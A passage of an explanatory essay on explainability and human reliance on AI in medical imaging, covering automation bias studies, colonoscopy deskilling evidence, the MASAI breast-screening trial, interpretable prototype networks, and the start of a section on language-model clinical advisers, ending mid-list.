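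Later research has not much strengthened the case for heat maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, rated only eight of the studies it covered as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans alone, then with a model's prediction, and then with a saliency map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map added, but the second increase could be due to chance.

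### Wrong suggestions and the reader's experience

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one's own judgement would have been better. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists for this bias in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, and saw a suggested rating for each that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

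| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups of radiologists performed almost equally well. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of the images wrong.

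The radiologists never rated the images without a suggestion, so nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have got right alone. If those images were difficult, that explains part of the gap. Ten correct suggestions in a row may also have led the radiologists to trust the system more than they would have trusted one with a mixed record.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers gave a normal rating 19 times out of 30 without the AI but only 7 times out of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 normal ratings to 14, and very experienced readers gave 19 both times. With so few readers, the lack of change among the very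 experienced ones may not hold elsewhere.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made doctors significantly less accurate whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or from a person. Opacity is therefore unlikely to be the whole cause of automation bias, although a colleague can answer questions about their advice.

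Training physicians in AI literacy may not stop them from following a model's wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites a trial in which physicians with this training still did so. It also warns that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or weak designs, which do not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

### When radiologists give AI too little weight

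Doctors can also rely on AI too little. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 Stanford patients. The radiologists read some X-rays with no other information and others with a network's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The network used only the X-ray. The researchers compared every estimate with the average opinion of five chest specialists, so "accuracy" here means agreement with those specialists.

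The network's AUROC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined a radiologist's own estimate with the network's reached 0.88, so the predictions could have improved most radiologists' estimates. When they saw the predictions, their estimates moved 18% closer to the network's but on average no closer to the specialists'. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

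On average, the gains and losses from AI predictions cancelled out. The predictions helped radiologists when the network gave an abnormality a very low probability, and made their performance worse when the probability was near the middle of the scale. About 48% of the radiologists improved with AI.

To find out what was going wrong, Agarwal's team estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source, using 68 who had read the same patients both with and without predictions:

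ln(odds after seeing the AI) = b × (strength of the AI's evidence) + d × ln(reader's own odds)

A reader who correctly combines the AI's evidence with their own has b = d = 1, provided that the strength of the AI's evidence includes only what it adds. The researchers define automation bias as b greater than d and automation neglect as b less than d. They estimated b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, which is strong automation neglect. The radiologists also acted as if the AI's evidence were independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

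An invented example shows the effect of these two mistakes. Of 1,000 patients, 200 are sick. A radiologist flags 160 of the sick patients and 160 of the 800 healthy ones, so a flagged patient has a 50% chance of being sick. The AI also flags 160 sick patients and 160 healthy ones. Because the same shadows can fool both, many of the healthy patients the AI flags are ones the radiologist flagged too. The table covers the 320 patients the radiologist flagged.

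| | AI flags the patient too | AI does not flag the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Sick | 144 | 16 |
| Healthy | 80 | 80 |
| Correct probability of disease | 64% | 17% |
| Reader who assumes independence | 80% | 20% |
| Same reader with b = 0.26 | 59% | 41% |

Across all patients, the AI flags 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy, a ratio of 4. A reader who assumes independence multiplies the 50:50 odds by 4 and gets an 80% probability of disease. But among patients the radiologist has already flagged, the AI flags 90% of the sick and 50% of the healthy, so the correct multiplier is 1.8, which gives 64%.

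A reader who makes both mistakes multiplies the odds by 4^0.26, or about 1.4. This gives a 59% chance that the patient is sick, which is close to the right answer because the mistakes nearly cancel. When the AI disagrees, they do not cancel, and the reader believes the chance is 41% when the true figure is 17%.

Ignoring the overlap can even move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients, and a radiologist who sees a shadow puts the chance of disease at 50%, while the AI's estimate is 30%. The AI's estimate comes from the same shadow, so it may be a reason for the radiologist to lower the 50%. A radiologist who ignores the overlap would raise it instead, because 30% is higher than 10%. In the experiment, AI predictions between 20% and 60% raised the radiologists' estimates on average, when correct reasoning would have lowered them.

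Ignorance of the network's abilities probably doesn't explain this. Agarwal's team told participants how the network compared with radiologists, showed them its output for 50 example patients and tested their understanding of the instructions. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports automation neglect in another experiment on AI advice and in a new analysis of the radiologists' data.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should leave most cases to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, unless training can correct these mistakes. This conclusion depends partly on how good the network is and how it presents its predictions. The neurosurgeons in the brain scan study did improve when they saw a prediction.

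### Three meanings of trust

The mammography and chest X-ray results are compatible, because the same person can rely on AI too much in some cases and too little in others. Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree about whether disease is present on 100 X-rays, and the AI is right about 70 of them. If the doctor defers to the AI half the time, regardless of who is right, the doctor accepts 15 wrong suggestions and rejects 35 correct ones.

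| When the doctor gives way | Times the doctor gives way | Times the doctor ends up right |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 30 |
| Half the time, at random | 50 | 50 |
| Always | 100 | 70 |
| Only when the AI is right | 70 | 100 |

Studies that claim to measure trust in AI may measure any of three things:

- **Stated trust** is what clinicians say in a questionnaire. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, a systematic review from 2024, found that explanations raised perceived trust in four of seven imaging studies. In one of the studies, 70% of the pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust.
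- **Agreement** is how often or how closely clinicians follow the model. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) found that adding an explanation to a suggested prescription did not make doctors follow it significantly more closely.
- **Appropriate reliance** means following the model when it is right and rejecting its advice when it is wrong. Measuring this requires cases of both kinds, such as Jabbour's and Dratsch's teams used.

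Only measuring appropriate reliance shows whether clinicians can catch errors in the advice. An explanation that made clinicians accept every suggestion would raise agreement and probably stated trust, but they would also accept every mistake. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) found that explained advice made clinicians more accurate, but all the advice in that experiment was correct, so a clinician who accepted it without thinking would have scored perfectly.

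AI advice can make clinicians more confident without improving their judgement. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists reviewed mammograms again after seeing an AI's output. Some kept their original rating but changed how confident they were in it, most often because they trusted the AI more than their first impression.

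It is also hard to count how often clinicians accept an AI's errors. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) counts a trainee's answer as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion, but the trainee might have made the same mistake alone. Comparing the answer with one the trainee gave before seeing the advice would show whether the trainee switched to the AI's answer.

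### Skill after a period of AI use

A clinician who is supposed to catch an AI's mistakes must be able to do the task without it. Researchers have studied whether AI weakens this ability in colonoscopy, where a doctor uses a camera to look for growths called polyps in the bowel. Some polyps, known as adenomas, can turn into cancer. The AI marks possible polyps on the live video.

The most recent trial found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

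| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start.

The inexperienced doctors' result is hard to interpret. Their colonoscopies in the first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average. They would normally improve over that time, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven doctors also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

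*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Polish study that caused alarm, covered 19 experienced doctors at four centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. In the three months before AI was introduced, doctors found an adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies performed without AI.

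There are several reasons to doubt that AI caused this fall:

- The study had no comparison group of doctors who worked through the same months without AI.
- Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the additional patients may have had fewer adenomas.
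- Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the researchers did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which can strongly affect how many adenomas they find.
- The steepest falls occurred at the two centres with the highest initial rates. Unusually high rates tend to drop back towards the average by themselves.

The odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after AI was introduced, even when the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They could not adjust for the heavier workload in the same way.

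Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies performed with AI, which is no better than the 28.4% they had achieved before the software arrived. A change in patients or workload could have lowered detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that AI made up for only part of the skill that doctors had lost, but the figures fit either explanation. If doctors did lose skill, earlier randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because some doctors in the comparison groups had become worse at working without it.

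The Norwegian trial is evidence against a decline as large as the Polish one among experienced doctors. Its 95% interval allows for a fall of up to 24% in their odds of finding a polyp. But the trial did not count polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it could have missed a loss of skill in finding those. Its doctors also stopped using AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors alternated between working with and without it and may have been less attentive on days without it.

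AI could also affect which growths doctors notice. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the journal *Endoscopy*, discusses a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues. Doctors' adenoma detection kept improving even when they worked without AI, which suggests that they were not losing skill. But they found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it. The letter suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. The study was observational, so the two groups of patients may have differed in unmeasured ways. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026), no randomised trial has yet shown that AI-assisted colonoscopy reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

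### What clinicians say they need

Clinicians and developers often want different information about a model. Mingels (2026) reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians mainly wanted to know when a system's output was relevant to a patient and what to do about it, and were less interested in how the system worked. The experts tended to offer technical characteristics and performance figures. Some clinicians had learned what a system could do by experimenting with it.

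Sixteen interviews cannot show how common these views are, and clinicians may not know which information would help them catch errors. Some of the emergency physicians who used Sepsis Watch did want to know how it had reached its predictions. Mingels also found that clinicians' needs varied with their role and the situation.

Technical explanations may be more useful to people who have time to investigate a model before anyone uses it on patients. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care, in which a visit from a priest was a strong sign that a patient would soon die. A developer who found this could remove the input, as the pneumonia researchers could remove asthma from their model. A doctor who saw the same explanation on a night shift could only decide whether to ignore the score.

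The Dutch clinicians largely relied on their institutions to make sure a system was trustworthy and to settle who was responsible for it. They also reported having little legal or organisational support for dealing with its errors.

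## Breast screening: opaque readers and networks built to be inspected

In Dratsch's experiment, false suggestions led even very experienced radiologists to misjudge mammograms. The experiment does not show whether a network does more harm than good in ordinary screening, where its advice is usually right. A Swedish trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), tested this on more than 105,000 women. It was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening with published results when AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reported its final findings.

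### How the network sorted mammograms

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The second reader finds a few extra cancers, but many countries are short of breast radiologists. The MASAI trial tested whether a network could pick out the mammograms that need two readers.

The network was Transpara version 1.7.0, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that its developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. It is opaque because it is a deep network and because the company does not share its code.

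A computer randomly assigned each woman to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers. In the AI group, screening worked as follows:

1. The network gave the mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. ScreenPoint had calibrated the scale so that about a tenth of mammograms would fall into each of ten bands.
2. One radiologist read the mammogram if it was in bands 1 to 9, and two read it if it was in band 10.
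3. In bands 8 to 10, the network also marked suspicious spots. Radiologists read the image without the marks first and then switched them on.
4. The radiologists decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. Their instructions were to recall anyone in the top 1% of scores unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

The software failed to process 342 mammograms, and those women got standard reading instead. These were loud failures with a simple remedy.

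Radiologists could see the risk score while they read the mammograms. Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence them, so that they would look harder when they knew cancer was common in a group and raise fewer false alarms when they knew it was rare.

### Cancers found and cancers missed

The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due.

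| | AI-supported | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists found 29% more cancers per woman screened and did 44% fewer readings. Most of the 76 extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. Another 23 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and sometimes never would. Treating a cancer that would never have spread can harm a woman for no benefit. However, the AI group had no more of the lowest-grade in situ cancers than the other group. Lång and colleagues add that a more sensitive test may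 find unusually many cancers the first time a programme uses it, and fewer in later rounds.

Interval cancers are the trial's closest measure of silent failures, although some grow only after the screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported 12% fewer with AI support, 82 compared with 93. That difference could easily be chance. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the result met that criterion. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, also calls the reduction nonsignificant. AuntMinnie's headline has the direction wrong, because the group screened with AI support had fewer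 interval cancers.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but harmless cancers may account for part of it. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers, or 338 ÷ (338 + 82) for the AI group. Finding a harmless cancer raises this figure without helping anyone. If all 76 extra cancers were harmless, which is very unlikely, excluding them would lower the sensitivity to 262 ÷ (262 + 82), or 76%.

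The network's scores separated the women well. These are the figures for the first 39,690 women with a score:

| Score band | Women | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The table may make the network look slightly better than it is. Women in the lower bands had only one reader, who knew their scores were low, so cancers in those bands were easier to miss.

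Radiologists often overruled the highest scores. Of the same women, 490 had scores in the top 1%, but the radiologists recalled only 189 of them despite their instructions. Of those 189, 136 had cancer. The radiologists overruled the network without knowing how it had reached its scores, which counts against the claim that opacity prevents expert oversight. They could look at the marked spot and judge it for themselves, which is the same advantage Rudin sees in software that outlines organs.

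### What MASAI leaves open

Radiologists at one unit in Malmö did all the readings, on images from one model of scanner. Fourteen of the 16 had more than five years' experience in breast imaging. Less experienced readers might overrule the network less often, or overrule it when it is right. Sweden also recalls few women by international standards, and the trial did not record ethnicity.

The score bands may also shift between populations. ScreenPoint had aimed for about 10% of mammograms in band 10, but only 7.2% of those in the Swedish trial fell in that band. This caused no apparent harm there, but a threshold can matter a great deal when the images change, as it did for the chest X-ray networks that missed almost all edema at Stanford.

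A new version of the software is, strictly speaking, untested. Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's mammograms, run later versions on them and compare the results with the known outcomes. This would show whether a new version gives worse scores, but not how radiologists would respond to those scores. They also call for hospitals to monitor the software in use, and they warn that radiologists could come to rely on it too much as they grow used to it.

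Results may depend on how a programme uses the network. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a design in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's output, and a high AI score sends the case to a joint meeting even if neither radiologist was worried. Hernström and colleagues cite two earlier studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which programmes added AI to human reading in other ways and found only 4–5% more cancers. The software also differed, so the workflow may not fully explain the difference in results.

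The trial did not measure deaths, and the software's effect on costs is still unclear. At 50 readings an hour, it would have saved one radiologist 4.6 months of work on the first 80,000 women, but a programme has to pay for the software. The trial shows that this opaque reader worked well with these radiologists, but it did not include an interpretable network, so it does not show whether one would have worked as well.

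### The argument that proven accuracy is enough

Some philosophers and doctors think that a trial like MASAI is all anyone should ask for. The philosopher Alex John London made the case in 2019, and Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, set it out before replying to it. Together with two papers from 2021, it amounts to this:

1. Doctors already use treatments that nobody fully understands. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain.
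2. Testing is a better guide than a plausible theory. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Trials proved them wrong.
3. Explaining an opaque model afterwards does not make it safe. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, argue that current methods cannot give doctors reliable reasons for a decision about an individual patient. Babic, Gerke and colleagues wrote in *Science* that such explanations produce "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works.
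4. Insisting on a simpler model can mean accepting a less accurate one, and patients pay for the difference in missed disease and needless tests. London called a blanket preference for simple models "a lethal prejudice" unless they bring benefits that make up for the risk.
5. Regulators should therefore ask for good trials, and not for explanations.

Rudin accepts the third step but rejects the fourth, because she denies that readable models must be less accurate. Her evidence for this is weaker for images than for tabular data, so the breast-imaging networks she and her colleagues built matter to the argument.

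Babic and colleagues agree with her more than their conclusion suggests. They criticize post hoc explanations, which they distinguish from models that are interpretable from the start. They think requiring interpretable models would reduce accuracy in image recognition and genetics. But if a hospital has too few dialysis machines and a model decides who gets one, they would use an interpretable model even if it were somewhat less accurate, because patients are owed a fair procedure with reasons they can examine.

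Hatherley and colleagues dispute the argument's assumption that an accurate model will lead to healthier patients. Doctors have to interpret a model's output before it can help anyone. The paper cites research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a program's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. This tendency is more common when people find the program opaque. The paper also cites interviews in which some pathologists wanted software only to draw their attention to suspicious areas and did not need it to be very accurate. A less accurate model that doctors understand could therefore do more good than a more accurate one that they ignore.

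This is a good reason to test people and software together. The MASAI trial did so, which answers the objection for one product in one setting. Hatherley and colleagues give no example of patients doing better with the less accurate, more readable model, so their claim remains a possibility.

The comparison with drugs also has a weakness. Aspirin tablets are chemically the same from year to year, but a network's maker updates it and hospitals run it on new scanners. A trial of version 1.7.0 is therefore weaker evidence about later versions than a trial of aspirin is about tablets made later.

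The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk correctly predicted who would die under usual care. The mistake would have been to use it for a different decision that nobody had tested, such as which patients to send home. A trial of that use would have revealed the problem through the deaths of people with asthma, but researchers found it by reading the model, without putting patients at risk. Whether this protection is worthwhile depends on how much accuracy is lost by making a model readable, and researchers have begun to measure that loss for models that analyze images.

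### Networks that compare an image with past cases

Doctors often justify a diagnosis by pointing out that a patient's scan looks like one they have seen before. A prototype network makes its predictions in a similar way. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, describe the standard design, known as ProtoPNet, which Rudin helped to invent:

1. A convolutional network turns the image into a grid. Each cell holds a list of numbers, called features, that describe one patch of the image.
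2. The model stores a set of prototypes. Each is the feature list of a patch from a training image, so a person can look at the patch.
3. For each prototype, the software measures the distance to every patch of the new image and keeps the closest match.
4. It converts the distance into a similarity score, which is high when the distance is small.
5. It multiplies each similarity by a weight, adds up the results for each diagnosis and converts the totals into probabilities.

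The original ProtoPNet used the similarity score

s = ln((d + 1)/(d + ε)),

where d is the squared distance and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Donnelly and colleagues use a different measure, based on the angle between the two lists of features, but the other steps are the same.

In an example with invented numbers, a network has only two prototypes, a spiky edge from a cancer and a smooth edge from a harmless lump, and describes each patch with two features. A new mammogram has two patches, A with features (3, 2) and B with features (1, 3).

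| | Spiky edge (cancer) | Smooth edge (harmless) |
|---|---|---|
| Stored features | (3, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Squared distance to patch A | 1 | 9 |
| Squared distance to patch B | 8 | 2 |
| Similarity of the closest patch | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Weight | 3 | 2 |
| Points | 2.08 | 0.81 |

The probability of cancer is e^2.08 ÷ (e^2.08 + e^0.81), or 78%. A radiologist can check this result by putting patch A beside the stored spiky edge and deciding whether they look alike. If the stored "spiky edge" was actually a marker on the film, the radiologist could ask for that stored example to be removed. Setting its weight to zero would cut the probability to 31%.

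Unlike a saliency map, this display shows the similarities and weights from which the model calculates its answer. But a person can follow only the last steps of that calculation, because the features still come from a deep network with millions of parameters.

### Teaching a network where to look

A prototype can capture a shortcut as easily as a tumour. Donnelly and colleagues note that medical prototype networks often respond to irrelevant parts of an image or store several copies of the same prototype. Alina Barnett, Rudin and others at Duke worked on the first problem in 2021 with IAIA-BL, a prototype network for breast lumps.

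IAIA-BL copies part of a radiologist's reasoning. It first judges whether the edge of a lump is smooth, blurred or spiky, and then uses those judgements to estimate the chance of cancer. For a small share of the training images, radiologists outlined the exact area that showed the type of edge. Training then minimised a total of the form

classification error + λ × (prototype response outside the outlined area),

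where λ sets how heavily the second part counts. A prototype that responded to healthy tissue or lettering raised the total, so training pushed it back towards the edge of the lump. The remaining images needed only a label for the whole picture, which kept the radiologists' work manageable.

The Duke team found that IAIA-BL classified the edges of lumps at least as accurately as an opaque network trained on the same data. This supports Rudin's view that constraints need not make an image model worse. But IAIA-BL does a narrower task than Transpara, because it assesses a lump that somebody has already found, whereas a screening network has to search whole mammograms, most of which show nothing wrong.

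The outlines let the radiologists' knowledge shape what the network learned, whereas a saliency map may reveal only after training that a network relies on a chest drain or a marker. But the radiologists had to know in advance which areas mattered, and the penalty would discourage the network from using any useful sign of cancer outside the outlines.

### Mirai, AsymMirai and the price of readability

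A network that predicts future cancer is harder to constrain in this way, because radiologists cannot outline a tumour that does not exist yet. Mirai, an opaque network from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Massachusetts General Hospital, uses the four images of a standard mammogram to estimate a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next one to five years.

Researchers at Duke and Emory, including Rudin, suspected that Mirai relied heavily on differences between the left and right breasts. In 2024 they published AsymMirai, which keeps Mirai's early layers but replaces the rest with a calculation that a person can describe. It lines up the features of the two breasts, subtracts one side from the other at each position and bases the risk score on the places where they differ most. A radiologist can see which area raised the score and compare it with the same area on the other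 breast.

The team compared the two networks on 210,067 mammograms from 81,824 patients at Emory:

| Cancer within | Mirai AUROC | AsymMirai AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Five years | 0.71 | 0.66 |

Both gaps were statistically significant. At one year, Mirai ranks a pair of women wrongly about 16% of the time and AsymMirai about 21%. In a programme that offers extra scans to the women with the highest scores, AsymMirai's higher error rate would lead some women to miss those scans, which is the kind of harm London warned about.

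AsymMirai uses a single idea, so a richer readable model might recover some of the lost performance. AsymMirai itself did much better, with a three-year AUROC of 0.92, among 183 patients in whom it highlighted the same tissue on repeated mammograms. That group is small and selected, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform in ordinary screening.

AsymMirai also partly explains Mirai. Their scores had a correlation of about 0.7, so asymmetry accounts for roughly half of the variation in Mirai's scores. Because AsymMirai uses Mirai's early layers, a radiologist can see where the network finds a difference between the breasts but not always what the difference is.

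### Letting experts edit the network

A bad prototype is easier to spot than to remove. A developer normally has to change the training procedure and retrain the network, which can take days, and the fault may return. Donnelly and colleagues call this the interaction bottleneck. They address it by computing a large part of a Rashomon set, the collection of models that fit the data about equally well, and letting an expert choose among those models.

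Calculating every good prototype network would be impossible, so they keep the features and the prototypes fixed and vary only the final weights. Near the best weights, the model's error rises in a predictable curve. For a single weight w, with best value w*, the error L is about

L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½h(w − w*)²,

where h measures how steeply the error rises. Suppose the tolerance is an increase of 0.05. A prototype with w* = 2 and h = 0.01 can go, because setting w to zero adds only 0.02. One with w* = 3 and h = 0.02 has to stay, because removing it would add 0.09.

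When a model has many prototypes, their weights affect one another, and the acceptable combinations form an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in many dimensions. To remove a prototype, the software keeps only the slice of the ellipsoid where that prototype's weight is zero, then rebalances the other weights. In one bird model, removing one prototype roughly doubled the weight of another. If no such slice exists, the software reports that the prototype cannot be removed without losing too much accuracy. Users can also set a minimum weight for a prototype or add new prototypes from other training patches.

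Donnelly and colleagues tested the method with 31 non-experts recruited online. The researchers had added coloured squares to the training photographs of 100 bird species, a different colour for each species, so that the network learned to recognise squares instead of birds. Participants looked through the prototypes and removed those that showed only a square. They removed 81 on average and finished in about 34 minutes. The researchers then gave the same lists of removals to three other methods.

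| Method | Average computing time | Average change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing from the Rashomon set | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 |
| Retraining the final weights | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 |
| Retraining with ProtoPDebug, an earlier tool | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 |
| Setting the weights to zero | almost none | −6.4 |

The new method was about 45 times as fast as ProtoPDebug, whose results also varied widely between participants. Its speed advantage over simply retraining the final weights was much smaller, but after such retraining the "removed" prototypes can still influence the predictions.

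A coloured square is also far easier to spot than most medical shortcuts. Nobody in the study was a clinician, and the method has not yet been shown to help a radiologist find a comparable shortcut in a mammogram.

The researchers tried one medical task themselves, using 11,720 images of skin lesions. They judged that ten of the network's 21 prototypes were either unrelated to the lesion or duplicates of other prototypes. Removing nine of them raised accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. The software blocked the removal of the tenth, and when the researchers overrode it, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

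Donnelly and colleagues present the refusal as a safeguard against a harmful edit, but it could also be a sign that the network depends on something it should not. The software judges each edit by how it affects performance on the training data, and a shortcut improves that performance. In the collapsed-lung images, a prototype of a chest drain would have been among the hardest to remove. An expert needs to investigate the data before accepting such a refusal, and may need to collect new images or retrain the whole network.

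This work weakens the claim that nobody can quickly correct a fault in a deep network, provided the software lets people remove that fault. The speed comes from readable prototypes, so it does not extend to a network such as Transpara.

### When similar patches do not look similar

The readable part of a prototype network depends on a measure of similarity that people did not define. The network may compute nearly the same features for two patches that look quite different to a radiologist, or different features for two that look identical. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann et al., 2021) demonstrated this and showed that changes as minor as JPEG compression, which people barely notice, could lead a ProtoPNet to make comparisons that made no sense. Hospitals compress and process images differently, so the problem could appear when a network from one hospital is used at another.

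When two patches presented as a match look different, the radiologist has a reason to distrust the result. A convincing pair is more worrying if the network actually matched the patches on something else, such as the grain of the image. The display would then give the radiologist false confidence, much as Babic and colleagues fear post hoc explanations will.

There is little evidence on how radiologists judge these comparisons. In the doctoral thesis *Human-Aligned Deep Learning* (Carloni, 2025), an experienced radiologist reviewed a ProtoPNet for breast lumps, assessing whether the prototypes were good, whether the network responded to clinically valid areas and whether the overall explanations were relevant. Carloni concludes that the explanations matched a radiologist's point of view. But the network's AUROC was only about 0.72 in the 2022 conference paper on the same work, so an expert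 can find a mediocre model's explanations satisfying. A single favourable review measures something close to stated trust, not whether the comparisons help radiologists notice when the network is wrong.

Newer breast-imaging models offer explanations in words. Mammo-CLIP, which Ghosh, Poynton and colleagues published in 2024, was trained on pairs of screening mammograms and radiologists' reports, so it can connect a phrase such as "suspicious calcifications" with an image. A companion method, Mammo-FActOR, highlights the part of the mammogram that corresponds to a given sentence in a report. Radiologists can question such sentences more easily than a list of features or an uncaptioned heat map, because they already write and read them.

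A sentence may describe a mammogram correctly without explaining the model's prediction. If Mammo-FActOR highlights a cluster of calcifications, it shows where the model locates what the sentence describes, but a cancer score from the same model could depend on something else in the image. A prototype network calculates its score by adding up its comparisons with prototypes. Mammo-FActOR links words to the image in a separate step, after the model has learned its features, so researchers would have to test that link as DeGrave's team tested saliency maps, by changing the highlighted area and checking whether the prediction changes.

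## Language models as clinical advisers

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text, and it writes its answer one piece at a time. The largest ones cost far more to train than the networks that read X-rays, and nobody can follow their calculations either. Rudin told AIhub that nobody yet knows what it would mean for them to be interpretable. But a doctor can ask a language model to justify its advice in writing and check its reasons against the patient, which is impossible with a bare risk score.

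Language models now do very well in simulations. A Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases, according to Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026). International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports that it was also more accurate than generalist physicians and chose tests with lower estimated costs. Work with real patients is at an earlier stage. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study at a single hospital in which physicians supervised every conversation. No conversation met the study's criteria for a safety stop, but physicians stepped in to correct or supplement up to six of them. The study did not compare the chatbot with ordinary history-taking. Much stronger evidence comes from clinics in Kenya.

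### The randomised trial of AI Consult

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officer's work during the visit:

1. The officer finishes one part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves on to the next.
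2. The software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, with instructions that include Kenyan guidelines and examples of minor and serious problems.
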